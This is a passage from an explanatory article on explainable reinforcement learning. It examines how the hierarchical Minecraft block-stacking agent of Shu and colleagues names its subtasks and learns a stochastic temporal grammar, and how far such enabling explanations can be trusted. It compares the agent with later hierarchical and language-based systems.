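# Explaining reinforcement learning agents through learned subtask structure

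## What it means to explain an action by the subtask it enables

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Engineers have applied it to board games, self-driving cars and traffic lights. A neural network usually makes the program's decisions, and a person who inspects the network sees only numbers. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to make such programs understandable to the people who build and use them.

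Some of these programs work through named subtasks, so their actions can be explained simply. For example, a robot picks up a block because it must hold the block before it can stack it. An enabling explanation like this one accounts for a subtask by naming the later subtask it makes possible. People can understand it without knowing about neural networks, but they may believe it too easily.

### The agent and its reward

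In reinforcement learning, an agent acts on an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the aim as finding the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards from the starting state onward. Researchers commonly make early rewards count for more than later ones by adding a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, so that the agent maximises R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on.

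The agent that stacks coloured blocks in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Xiong and Socher, 2017) has all of these parts. It acts in the video game Minecraft, where it sees an image of 84 by 84 pixels and receives a two-word instruction such as "Stack blue", which means putting one blue block on another. It has eight primitive actions, the smallest moves it can make: walking in four directions, turning in two, "pick up" and "put down". At the start of each episode, or attempt at a task, the game scatters blocks at random in one of two rooms and places the agent in the same room. The agent earns +1 when it completes the instructed task and loses 0.5 if it sets itself an impossible task, such as finding a block of a colour that is not there. Either event ends the episode, as does running out of time. Everything else earns zero. The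 discount factor is 0.95, so a success on the tenth decision is worth about 0.63 as seen from the first.

This reward scheme makes the agent's behaviour hard to explain from moment to moment. Under the instruction "Stack blue", the agent earns no reward for picking up the first block. The reward at that step therefore can't explain the action, which is valuable only because of what it lets the agent do afterwards.

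### Subtasks, skills and hierarchical policies

Shu and colleagues gave their agent a hierarchical policy, in which a higher level selects subtasks and a lower level carries them out. A flat policy, by contrast, maps the image and the instruction directly to a primitive action. A subtask is a part of a task with its own end condition. For example, "Get blue" ends when the agent holds a blue block. A skill is a learned policy that carries out one subtask or a family of them, such as getting a block of any colour. For "Stack blue", the top level typically produces the plan "Get blue", "Find blue", "Put blue". The agent takes one blue block, walks to the other, and sets the first on top. Getting a block usually begins with finding it, so "Find blue" also appears one level down, inside "Get blue".

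The usual formal version of a skill is the option. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define an option by three components:

- an initiation set, which marks the states in which the option may start;
- a policy, which chooses actions while the option runs;
- a termination function, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

A high-level policy chooses among the options. In the simplest arrangement, which the block-stacking agent uses, the chosen option runs to its end before the high-level policy chooses again. This can reduce hundreds of primitive actions to a handful of decisions, few enough to describe to a person.

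The initiation set seems the natural place to record a prerequisite, a condition that must hold before a subtask can be carried out. For "Put blue", it would contain only states in which the agent already holds a blue block. If every option had an accurate initiation set, one could read the prerequisites off it, which would supply much of the explanation. In practice, as Klissarov and colleagues note, researchers often assume that an option can start anywhere. In that case the initiation set records no prerequisites, and information about how subtasks depend on each other has to come from elsewhere. For the block-stacking agent, the closest substitute is a stochastic temporal grammar, a table of probabilities for which subtask choice follows which.

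A hierarchy may also be hard to understand. Klissarov and colleagues caution that only some hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. An option may be identified only by an index, or by a learned code that distinguishes one behaviour from another without describing either. "Option 7 makes option 3 possible" has the form of an enabling explanation, but it wouldn't help anyone who doesn't know what the options do. The block-stacking agent avoids this problem because people wrote its instructions in English before training began.

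### Explaining from the present and from the future

It is more common to explain an action by what the agent observed. A saliency map, for instance, is a heat map laid over the agent's image to mark the pixels that most influenced its choice. When the block-stacking agent picks up the blue block, a good map would highlight that block. This is useful because it could expose an agent that was responding to the wall behind the block instead, but it doesn't explain why the blue block matters to the agent.

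Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, similarly complain that a heat-map method, which its designers tried on the game Super Mario, shows a viewer only that Mario jumped to a certain spot because those pixels were the reddest. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also find that methods that rank the features of the current state hardly capture an agent's long-term motivation.

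*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from the years up to 2024. Among those that explain single actions, 54 do so by the importance of features in the current state and 31 by expected outcomes. Most of the 31 predict a future state or reward. Only one explains an action by the later actions it makes possible. It describes a 2011 program by Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith that advises students to take a course because it will let them take certain others afterwards. The count understates the interest in enabling explanations, because the survey classes hierarchical policies as explanations of whole policies and puts work on opportunity chains ("A enables B, and B causes C") under predicted states.

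Krajna and colleagues divide explanations into reactive ones, which draw only on the immediate moment, and proactive ones, which draw on longer-term consequences. In their example of a car that brakes, the reactive explanation is "A pedestrian appeared in front of the car." The proactive explanation adds that the car would otherwise have hit the pedestrian, who might have died. They observe that a listener with enough experience infers the proactive explanation from the reactive one, which is why the short answer satisfies most people. In chess or Go, the listener often cannot do this, because the use of a move may appear only many turns later. A newcomer watching an unfamiliar robot has the same difficulty.

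Explanations from hierarchical policies fall on the proactive side of this division, along with causal models, explanations by consequences, and methods that describe states through logical relations. In the hierarchical approach, as Krajna and colleagues describe it, the explanation for a subtask is that the agent must complete it before it can perform the next one. For example, the agent must find an object and pick it up before it can move it.

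One of the two drawbacks the survey lists is that people must define the subtasks. This comes directly from the block-stacking agent, whose designers say in their conclusion that they rely on humans to decide which skills it learns at each stage of training. The survey lists only two systems under hierarchical policies, so it offers little evidence about the approach as a whole, but the drawback clearly applies to this agent. People supplied the words "get", "find", "put" and "stack" and the order in which the agent met them. The agent learned from experience when to use each one. An enabling explanation of its behaviour therefore combines words that people chose with an arrangement that the agent learned, and a listener cannot tell from the sentence which part is which.

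The other drawback is that the explanation covers only the agent's current goal, not its whole policy. From "It picks up the block because it must hold the block before it can stack it", a reader can't predict what the agent would do if there were only one blue block in the room. Qing and colleagues raise the opposite objection, that explanations by subtask convey only the general intention of the high-level policy and cannot account for a specific step, such as why the agent went around a red block on the left. Both objections hold, because an explanation at the level of the subtask is too narrow to describe the whole policy and too coarse to account for each movement.

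### After, required for, for the sake of

The word "because" in an enabling explanation can stand for different relations. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, distinguish mechanistic explanations ("x happened because y happened") from teleological ones ("x happened in order to bring about y"). They asked 54 people to explain what vehicles did in 14 driving scenarios, and 382 others to rate the explanations. The best predictor of how good an explanation seemed was how strongly raters saw a purpose in it. People referred to the mental states of a self-driving car as readily as to those of a human driver.

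People like explanations that give a purpose, and they readily see purposes in behavior. According to *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), observers attribute intentions to an agent as long as its actions are not entirely random and make some sense as means to an end. Researchers do this too. In the braking example, Krajna and colleagues move from what would have happened to the pedestrian to what the car "didn't want" to happen, but nothing in the example supports the second step. Three relations between an earlier subtask A and a later subtask B need to be distinguished.

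**B usually follows A.** This claim is about frequency and can be checked by counting, but it does not show that B requires A. Shu and colleagues show a plan in which their agent calls "Find" twice in a row for the same block, because the first call ended before the agent reached it. Finding a block is not a prerequisite for finding it, even though one "Find" followed the other here.

**B cannot happen without A.** This is a fact about the environment, regardless of what the agent does. It does not imply that B usually follows A. An agent can put down only a block that it holds, but under the instruction "Get blue" the episode ends as soon as it has the block, so it never carries out "Put". The true prerequisite is often a condition, and the subtask is only one way to bring it about. In another of the published plans, the agent needs to be in front of its target but already starts the episode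 there, so it skips "Find".

**The agent did A for the sake of B.** This claim is about the agent, and neither counting nor knowledge of the game can establish it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give a testable definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if that other action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so its destruction was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

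The definition also covers intermediate steps. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were certain to be there. Suppose one blue block would end up on the other whatever the block-stacking agent did. Fetching the first block would then be pointless if the agent's only reason was to stack it. If the agent still fetched the block, it must have had another reason, either instead of stacking or in addition to it. Perhaps it picks up blue blocks because that earned reward earlier in training, when the instruction was "Get blue".

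Ward and colleagues' behavioural test agrees with their definition, which is based on the agent's beliefs and goals, only if the agent is robustly optimal (roughly, it adapts well whenever the environment changes) and changes its behaviour only to gain by doing so. Learned policies may not meet these conditions, because a neural network may carry on as before in an unfamiliar situation. If an agent keeps fetching blocks after the stack is assured, it may have had another purpose, or it may never have met such a case in training.

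### The three claims in an enabling explanation

Anyone who says that the agent "picks up the block because it must hold the block before it can stack it" makes three claims at once:

1. The agent is carrying out the named subtask.
2. That subtask really is a prerequisite of the next one.
3. The agent chose it for that reason.

An explanation of this kind can be wrong about what the subtask is, whether the later task depends on it, or why the agent is doing it, and any one of these errors can occur without the others. An agent whose high-level policy has selected "Get blue" may be walking towards a red block, so the subtask's name misdescribes what the agent is doing. The later task may not depend on the subtask if the subtask is a habit that the agent acquired in training and could drop without loss. Even when the agent is getting the block and needs to hold it before stacking, the stated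 reason can be wrong, because the agent might have picked up the block under any instruction. This last error is the hardest to notice, since everything the listener can see fits the explanation.

The claims also need different evidence. Checking the name means comparing the label with the behaviour. Checking the prerequisite requires knowing what the environment permits, and a record of successful episodes is a poor guide to that because it contains few attempts to do things in the wrong order. Checking the reason requires changing the situation and seeing whether the agent's choice changes with it. The following sections test each claim and examine how much of the explanation came from the agent's experience and how much a person had written in beforehand.

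## Training an agent that names its subtasks: the stochastic temporal grammar

The agent that stacks blocks in Minecraft can name its subtasks because its top level controls the level below with English words. When the top level selects "Get blue", the lower level takes those two words as input and fetches a blue block. The design dates from December 2017, and Shu and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018. Newer robots name their subtasks in much freer language, but surveys of explainable reinforcement learning still cite the design. It also includes a learned record of the order in which subtasks tend to occur, which an enabling explanation needs and names alone can't supply.

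The main aim was to build a single agent that could keep learning new skills, which is difficult with one policy network. Most methods at the time treated each task as a separate problem. Salesforce's blog post about the work, *Thinking out Loud*, compares building new skills from old ones to the way people use single-digit multiplication to learn multi-digit multiplication. An agent that learns like this needs a way to refer to its old skills, and the designers chose English so that people could follow what it was doing.

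### Adding tasks in stages

Every task is a pair of words, a skill and an item. The skills are "Find" (walk up to a block), "Get" (pick one up), "Put" (put one down) and "Stack" (set one on another of the same colour). The items are blocks in six colours, which makes 24 tasks.

Training begins with a flat policy that can already carry out the six "Find" tasks. People then add the "Get" tasks, the "Put" tasks, and the "Stack" tasks in successive stages. At each stage the agent keeps its entire previous policy as a base policy and learns a new policy that can instruct it. The finished agent's policy for stacking therefore contains the policy for putting down, which contains the policy for getting, which contains the original policy for finding.

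Shu and colleagues describe the "policy sketches" of Jacob Andreas, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine as the closest earlier method. In that method, a person writes out the sequence of subtask labels for each task, and the agent learns how to carry out each label. The block-stacking agent is not given these sequences. It has to discover that "Stack blue" can be done as "Get blue", "Find blue", "Put blue", and it can use primitive actions where no existing skill fits.

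### Choosing between an old skill and a new action

From the first added stage onward, the agent's policy consists of four sub-policies:

- The **base policy** is the complete policy from the previous stage. Training at the new stage leaves it unchanged.
- The **instruction policy** chooses a two-word instruction for the base policy to carry out.
- The **augmented flat policy** chooses a primitive action directly, without going through the base policy.
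- The **switch policy** decides, at each step, whether the base policy or the augmented flat policy will act.

The agent has an augmented flat policy because its old skills may not be enough for a new task. For example, an agent that knows only how to find blocks cannot get one without using the primitive action "pick up", which no "Find" task requires.

The instruction policy chooses the skill and the item separately, so the probability of "Find blue" is the probability of "Find" multiplied by the probability of "blue". Both probabilities depend on what the agent sees and on its task.

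Let e stand for the switch's choice, with e = 0 for the base policy and e = 1 for the augmented flat policy. Let g be the task, s the current state and g′ the instruction that the instruction policy has just chosen. If B gives the base policy's probability for a primitive action a, and F gives the augmented flat policy's, then the agent takes action a with probability

B(a | s, g′)¹⁻ᵉ × F(a | s, g)ᵉ

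Because e is always 0 or 1, the exponents select one policy and never blend the two. When e = 0, the second factor equals 1, so only the base policy counts. When e = 1, the first factor equals 1, so only the augmented flat policy counts. The base policy receives the instruction g′, while the augmented flat policy receives the original task g. During "Stack blue", for example, the base policy may receive only "Get blue", with no indication that the purpose is to stack.

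The base policy may itself be hierarchical. Given the task "Get blue", it then uses its own switch and may pass "Find blue" to a lower policy. The chain ends in primitive actions, and "Put blue" can require only one, "put down".

Shu and colleagues base their claim of interpretability on this arrangement. The agent can use an old skill only by issuing that skill's description, so it always describes the skill it has chosen. This description has an advantage over a caption that a separate program writes afterwards, because its words help cause the behaviour. Changing "blue" to "red", for example, changes the input to the base policy.

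The advantage has limits. When the switch selects a primitive action, the only description available is the name of that action, such as "turn left". The agent also does not plan a sequence such as "Get blue, Find blue, Put blue" in advance. It selects "Get blue", waits for that to finish, looks again, and selects the next instruction. When it sets off for the first block, it has not yet selected "Put blue", so a listener can't tell from the instruction alone what the block is for.

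### A table of what follows what

Tasks often have a natural order. Earlier researchers had used stochastic grammars to model this order in videos of people's activities, and Shu and colleagues adapted the idea to their agent's own choices, calling their model the stochastic temporal grammar (STG). The STG is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next item depends only on the current one. It is much simpler than a formal grammar and has no nested rules.

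The items in this chain are pairs, each consisting of a switch choice and an instruction. A short successful episode of "Stack blue" might leave this record at the top level:

(0, Get blue) → (0, Find blue) → (0, Put blue)

For each task, the STG stores the probability that an episode starts with each pair and that each pair follows any given pair. By the last stage, the base policy can carry out 18 tasks ("Find", "Get" and "Put" in six colours), so there are 36 possible pairs and 36 × 36 = 1,296 transitions for every task.

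All these probabilities start uniform. Whenever an episode earns the reward of +1, the training program adds it to a store of successful episodes and re-estimates the table from the whole store by maximum likelihood, which for a Markov chain means counting transitions. If "Get blue" occurred 100 times in successful episodes of "Stack blue" and "Find blue" came next 70 times, the estimate for that transition is 0.7.

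The agent then uses the table to adjust its own choices. At each step it multiplies the probability that the instruction policy gives to each instruction by the STG's probability for that instruction, given the previous pair and the task. It rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

adjusted probability of g′ ∝ I(g′ | s, g) × ρ(0, g′ | previous pair, g)

Here, I is the instruction policy, ρ is the STG's transition probability, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first step of an episode has no previous pair, so the agent uses the starting probabilities instead.

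To illustrate the effect in a single step with invented numbers, suppose the agent's task is "Stack blue", it has just finished "Get blue", and we consider only instructions about blue blocks.

| Next instruction | Instruction policy | STG | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find blue | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Get blue | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Put blue | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

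The instruction policy already favoured "Find blue", and the STG makes that preference much stronger. "Put blue" falls from 0.2 to about 0.10, even though both sources gave it 0.2, because both give "Find blue" a much higher probability. With the uniform table from the start of training, the instruction policy's probabilities would have stayed at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The agent also uses the STG to adjust the switch. For each value of e, it adds up the STG's probabilities over all instructions and multiplies the total by the switch policy's probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the switch policy gives the base policy 0.6 and a primitive action 0.4, while the STG's totals are 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.54 and 0.04, so after rescaling, the probability of handing over to the base policy rises from 0.6 to about 0.93. (The 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 in the table above would then be shares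 of the 0.9, which makes no difference after rescaling.) The STG has no effect on which primitive action the agent takes.

This makes the STG part of the agent, whereas a surrogate is a separate model that imitates an agent from outside without affecting its behavior. In the worked step, the STG raised the probability of "Find blue" from 0.5 to 0.83. An explanation can therefore cite the STG as a cause of the choice, but only a partial one, because the instruction policy also influenced the choice.

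The table also omits information that an explanation might need. It doesn't record the state of the game, such as whether the agent is holding a block, and it tracks only one previous step. If an agent finds a blue block, gets it, finds another and puts the first one down, the same "Find blue" row covers both searches, even though "Get" follows the first and "Put" follows the second. The neural network has to use the image to tell the two situations apart.

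The agent samples an instruction at every step, even when the switch has chosen a primitive action and the instruction goes unused. The pair (1, Find blue) therefore means that the agent took some primitive action and sampled "Find blue" without using it. The pair doesn't show which action the agent took, or that it looked for a blue block. The STG therefore has no entry for "pick up", the decisive action in "Get blue".

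The STG also creates a feedback loop, because it learns from successful episodes and influences which episodes occur. An ordering that worked a few times early on becomes more probable, so it appears in more successes and its probability rises further. Plain maximum likelihood gives a probability of zero to any transition that no successful episode has contained, and multiplying by zero rules it out however probable it is under the instruction policy. To avoid settling too early, Shu and colleagues have the top level choose at random for 10% of decisions at first, falling gradually to none, and they report that this is enough. Still, a high probability in the finished table may partly reflect the table's own earlier influence, and even without that influence, a frequent order does not prove a prerequisite.

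### What the agent learns without labels

Shu and colleagues describe the STG as learned through self-supervision. This is accurate in the narrow sense that nobody labels the episodes to show that "Get" should come before "Put". The STG learns from the agent's own switch choices and instructions, but the reward determines which episodes it learns from.

The reward depends on human input because someone had to write a test for whether "Get blue" or "Stack blue" has succeeded. People also chose the instructions and the stages, so Salesforce overstates its case when it says the method discovers the hierarchical relations between skills "without human input".

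The order of the stages affects what the STG can learn. During the "Get" stage, the base policy knows only the six "Find" tasks, so the table for "Get blue" can contain only "Find" instructions and primitive actions, and it is unsurprising that finding comes first. The "Stack" stage is a better test because the agent has 18 base tasks to choose from and must learn from success and failure which ones to use and in what order. Shu and colleagues write that a different order of stages should not change their main conclusions, but they report no experiment that tests this.

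The penalty for impossible instructions may have given the agent more help. The game penalises a search for a missing block, but it is unclear from the paper whether "Put blue" is also penalised when the agent's hands are empty. If it is, the designers built the prerequisite into the reward, and the agent merely learned it from the reward.

The self-supervision therefore covers only the frequencies, that is, how often one named subtask follows another when things go well.

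### Training the sub-policies

The agent's neural network turns each image of the game into 256 numbers and each instruction into 128. A recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next, combines them and passes the result to every sub-policy except the base policy. The inputs and outputs of each decision are thus easy to display, but the computation between them is as hard to interpret as in any other network.

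Shu and colleagues train these sub-policies with advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is an estimate, learned alongside it, of how much discounted reward the agent can expect from its current situation. After an episode, the algorithm computes the advantage of each choice by subtracting the critic's estimate from the discounted reward that actually followed. It makes a choice more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. For example, a success on the third decision is worth about 0.90 at the first, after discounting. If the critic estimated 0.60, the advantage is 0.30, and the agent becomes more likely to make that first decision again.

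Because the policy includes a switch, Shu and colleagues learn two value functions. The first takes only the state and task, and the algorithm uses its estimate from before the switch's choice to evaluate that choice. The second also takes the choice as input, and the algorithm uses it to evaluate the instruction that follows, so that the instruction does not get credit or blame for the switch. The instruction policy learns only from steps on which the base policy acted, and the augmented flat policy learns only from steps on which it acted.

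The algorithm reuses episodes from earlier versions of the policy. To correct for this, it weights each update by the choice's current probability divided by its probability when the episode was recorded. If the probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.6, the update counts double.

Training the switch, the instruction policy and the augmented flat policy all at once was unstable. The switch can't learn when to use the base policy while the instructions it receives keep changing. The solution was to train each of the three in turn for 500 iterations while holding the other two fixed.

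Each stage also follows a two-phase curriculum. In the first phase, the agent practises only the tasks it could already do before the stage began, because the new top level has not yet learned to use the base policy. Given "Find blue", for example, it can learn that passing down "Find blue" works. The second phase adds the new tasks once the agent's average reward on the old ones passes 0.9, measured over the latest 200 episodes of each.

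The first phase of the curriculum helps with explanation as well as speed. The agent earns the same reward for completing "Get blue" whether it uses the "Find" skill or only primitive actions. In principle, it could solve every new task with the augmented flat policy and have no named subtasks to report. The curriculum makes this less likely by getting the agent to reuse its skills before it meets new tasks.

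### The Minecraft results

Shu and colleagues compared the full agent with a flat policy and with three versions that each lacked one component: the STG, the alternating updates, or the second value function. On the first added stage, where the agent learns to get blocks, the full agent and all three reduced versions converged within 22,000 episodes. The flat policy's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was still below 0.8 by then. The full agent finished the first phase of the curriculum well ahead of the others.

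They then repeated the comparison on the full set of 24 tasks. All the methods started from the same agent, which had already been through the first phase, and differed only in their training after that. The full agent again learned fastest and ended with the highest average reward, by a larger margin than on the simpler set. In a separate comparison, training was slower without the curriculum.

The STG speeds up learning, especially on harder tasks, as its designers intended. But an agent without it also learned to get blocks, so the instruction policy can evidently learn a workable order by itself, at least for tasks this simple. A reader who looks only at the STG therefore misses what the instruction policy has learned about order.

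Two further experiments tested the trained agents in unfamiliar conditions. In one, the researchers removed the wall between the two small rooms to make one big room. The success rates were as follows.

| Task | Full agent, small room | Flat policy, small room | Full agent, big room | Flat policy, big room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 99.5% | 98.0% | 72.3% | 51.5% |
| Get | 97.0% | 96.5% | 64.8% | 45.0% |
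| Put | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stack | 95.5% | not reported | 61.3% | not reported |

The two agents perform almost equally in the small room, except that the flat policy has no result for "Stack" because four days of training on the full task set had not produced a decent policy. In the big room, both get much worse at finding and getting blocks, but the full agent declines less. Its success at "Find" falls by 27 percentage points, compared with 46.5 for the flat policy. "Put" is of little use for comparing the agents, since one primitive action can be enough to complete it.

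Shu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to persistence. In the big room, the base policy often fails to reach a distant block in one attempt, but the level above can repeat the instruction until the agent gets there. Salesforce gives a similar explanation for the repeated subtasks in its demonstration video. Each sub-policy has limited time, and the level above learns to repeat a subtask that runs out of time. An STG that learned from such episodes would give a high probability to "Find blue" following "Find blue" only because of the time limit in the software.

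In the other experiment, the researchers trained both agents to get a block when it was the only one in the room, and both learned to do it almost perfectly. The researchers then added other blocks as distractions. The full agent still got the right block 94% of the time, compared with 29% for the flat policy.

The flat policy could succeed in training without the colour word, because the only block in sight was always the right one. The same was true of the full agent, but its base policy could already find a block of a given colour, so it only had to pass the colour down correctly. The flat policy in the learning-speed tests started from the same "Find" policy and went on training it. If the one in this experiment did too, as seems likely, it was once able to find blocks by colour and lost that ability in further training. The full agent kept the ability because it left the old skill intact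 and called it by name.

Both experiments compare the complete design with a flat policy, so neither isolates the effect of the STG. The researchers attribute the gains in the big room and among distracting blocks to the hierarchy and its instructions. The evidence for the STG is the faster learning.

### Sample plans and no test with people

The paper offers little evidence of interpretability, although its title includes the word "interpretable". Shu and colleagues present sample plans, which they call typical, in one short paragraph and an appendix. Salesforce's video also shows the plan unfolding beside the agent's view, with the top level's current instruction underneath.

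These examples show that the agent can produce readable plans, but not how often it does, because the researchers don't say how they picked the examples or what share of decisions went to unnamed runs of primitive actions. They didn't ask anyone to read the plans, predict what the agent would do next, or spot a mistake. They list predicting future actions as a benefit of the STG but don't measure how accurate its predictions are. They also print none of the probabilities it learned, so a reader cannot check whether the table for "Stack blue" looks sensible.

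The success rates are some indirect evidence that the agent's words describe what it does. If it achieves "Find blue" 99.5% of the time in the small room, those words are a good description of its behaviour there. The distraction test supports this too, because an agent that told its base policy to find the wrong colour would usually have picked up the wrong block. But in the big room "Find" succeeds only 72.3% of the time, so the agent may announce "Find blue" and then fail to find the block. A listener can take the words as the name of the skill the agent has called, but can't assume that the skill will work.

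These results concern only whether the agent is carrying out the named subtask. The experiments provide no evidence about prerequisites or the agent's reasons, which is reasonable for a paper mainly about learning many tasks efficiently.

### How the grammar became a source of explanations

Shu and colleagues attributed the agent's interpretability to the instructions. They introduced the STG to help the agent learn by guiding its exploration. They also said it captures commonsense knowledge of the world, such as that "it is necessary to obtain an object before putting it down". This is true of the game, but the STG records only how often one choice followed another, and those frequencies can't establish that the order is necessary.

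*Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early survey of the field, presents the method in detail as one of four examples. The survey calls a method intrinsic if it builds an understandable model from the start, post-hoc if it explains a finished model, and local if it explains single decisions. The block-stacking agent was the only entry that was both intrinsic and local, so the survey had no other candidate for that category. Like the STG's designers, the survey treats the grammar as a way to improve efficiency and accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also uses the agent as an example and notes that a human wrote the skill descriptions. It adds that no general, well-performing method for deep reinforcement learning at the time made an agent's actions or intent transparent.

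In 2022, Krajna and colleagues described the STG as a summary of the transitions between tasks and concluded that the order of the tasks could supply enabling explanations. The STG is a natural choice for this because it is the only part of the agent that explicitly links a subtask to its successor. If the agent is getting a block, the STG can show that "Find" and then "Put" are likely to follow, even though the agent has selected neither. But treating one subtask as a condition for the next because it usually comes first was an interpretation, and Krajna and colleagues ran no experiment on the agent to support it.

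The stronger reading has since become standard. Saulières (2026) writes that the agent learns the STG to capture dependencies, such as "Get" being necessary before "Put". His survey places the agent among 20 works on hierarchical policies, 12 of which focus on interpretability, and he notes that researchers originally developed such policies for performance and generalisation. So when a survey lists the method under explanation, the classification is based on how the structure looks to a reader, not on a finding that it helps anyone.

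### Keeping the words and dropping the table

Researchers who built later agents adopted the instructions more readily than the grammar. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent whose high-level policy issues language instructions and whose separately trained low-level policy carries them out. Because the low-level policy learns independently of any particular high-level policy, several high-level policies can share it. The high-level policy chooses each instruction from the current state alone, so it has no counterpart to the STG. An observer can read each instruction but has to infer how it connects to the next.

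*Improving Long-Horizon Imitation Through Instruction Prediction* (2023) groups the block-stacking agent with other hierarchical methods that learn from language, and argues that the amount of language data available limits how good such policies can be. This objection applies only loosely to the block-stacking agent, which has 24 fixed phrases. It needs no collection of human sentences, but it can't describe anything outside those phrases. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues instead collected unrestricted language from people who were solving tasks in a simulated 3D world, and used it to shape the subgoals that their agent could set. This required more human input but gave the agent a far larger vocabulary. The agent did better than agents that copied expert behaviour and better than a hierarchical agent that learned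 without the human subgoals.

*HERAKLES* (2025) extends the growing task set to agents that use large language models. Once its low-level policy has mastered a goal, the high-level policy can use that goal as a new option, much as the "Get" skill becomes available for stacking. *Select-to-Act* (2026) splits written advice about a task into single-sentence tips, and a high-level policy selects the tip that the low-level policy should follow. In this method, people supply partial hints about how to do the task as well as names for its parts.

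In robotics, naming a subtask before acting is now an established technique. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models, describes several versions. RT-H uses short descriptions of movements, such as "move arm forward", as a step between the task and the robot's actions, and people can correct the robot through these descriptions. Hi Robot uses a model trained on images and text to break a complex request into steps for a separate low-level policy. π0.5 uses a single network to predict a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generate movements to match.

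The survey cautions that reasoning inside a single policy does not necessarily create a hierarchical interface. For explanation, it matters whether the words control the movement. They do in the block-stacking agent, because the base policy receives the instruction and never sees the original task. The survey also recommends measuring success separately at each level, to distinguish bad plans from bad execution. This would have helped with Shu and colleagues' results for the big room. When "Stack blue" failed there, as it did in almost four cases out of ten, the agent may have chosen the wrong subtask, or chosen the right one and never reached the block. We can't tell which from the overall success rate.

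## Choosing the subtasks: skills defined by people and skills the agent discovers

The stochastic temporal grammar counts how often one subtask follows another, so it needs a list of subtasks first. That list also limits the possible explanations. If an agent has no subtask called "Get", nobody can explain its movement towards a block as getting the block, however well it has learned the order of the other subtasks.

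In most systems with named subtasks, people list the subtasks and the agent learns using only those. In some newer methods, an algorithm that looks for recurring behaviour, or a language model, does part of this work. These methods reduce the human input, but much of it is still needed at other stages.

### What people supply in advance

The designer of such an agent may supply the list of subtasks, their names and end conditions, the order in which the agent practises them, and some skills it has already learned. Shu and colleagues supplied some of each for the block-stacking agent. Three other systems divide the work differently between the designer and the agent.

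Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, gave their agent only the names of the subtasks, in the right order. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Autonomous Inference of Subtask Dependencies* (2020) describes an agent that works out how subtasks depend on each other and records this as a subtask graph. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, took explanations from an agent that makes soup with a human partner in the video game Overcooked.

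| System | List and names | End conditions | Order of training | Skills trained in advance | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-stacking agent | People (24 tasks) | People | People, in stages | "Find" | Which subtask to call, and what tends to follow it |
| Policy sketches | People, with the sequence for each task | Learned | A rule that puts short tasks first | None | How to carry out each subtask and when to stop |
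| Subtask graph inference | People | People | A curriculum for the skills | One for each subtask | The subtasks' prerequisites and rewards |
| Overcooked agent | People (12 subtasks) | People | Lower level, then higher level | The whole lower level | Which subtask to choose at each step |

In all four systems, people supply the list of subtasks and their names. Policy sketches also require a sequence of subtasks for each task, which the other systems do not, but they otherwise need the least preparation.

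The Overcooked list shows how a designer can choose subtasks systematically. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, the agent's designers (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) listed every possible result of the game's "interact" button, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and added "unknown" for everything else. A press of the button clearly marks the end of a subtask, but the list has no name for anything a player does without the button, such as stepping aside for a partner.

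The designers also prevented the higher level from selecting impossible subtasks, such as "place onion in pot" when the agent has no onion. So if the explanation for picking up an onion is that the agent must hold one before it can fill the pot, that prerequisite comes from a rule that people wrote into the program.

### Policy sketches: giving only the names

A policy sketch is a short sequence of subtask names. Andreas and colleagues tested the idea mainly in a two-dimensional crafting game inspired by Minecraft. The sketch for making a plank is "get wood, use toolshed", and the one for a stick is "get wood, use workbench". The agent isn't told what "get wood" means or when it has done it, and it earns a reward only for the finished plank or stick.

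The name gets its meaning because several tasks share it. Each name has its own small neural network, which is used in every task whose sketch contains that name. At each step the network chooses either a primitive action or "stop", which passes control to the next name in the sketch. If the network for "get wood" headed for the toolshed, it would help when the task is to make planks but waste time when the task is to make sticks. Collecting wood helps with both, so training favours it.

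The training method is a form of actor-critic, like the block-stacking agent's. For a subtask b whose network has parameters θ, each update is

θ ← θ + (α/D) Σ ∇log π(a | s) × (q − c(s))

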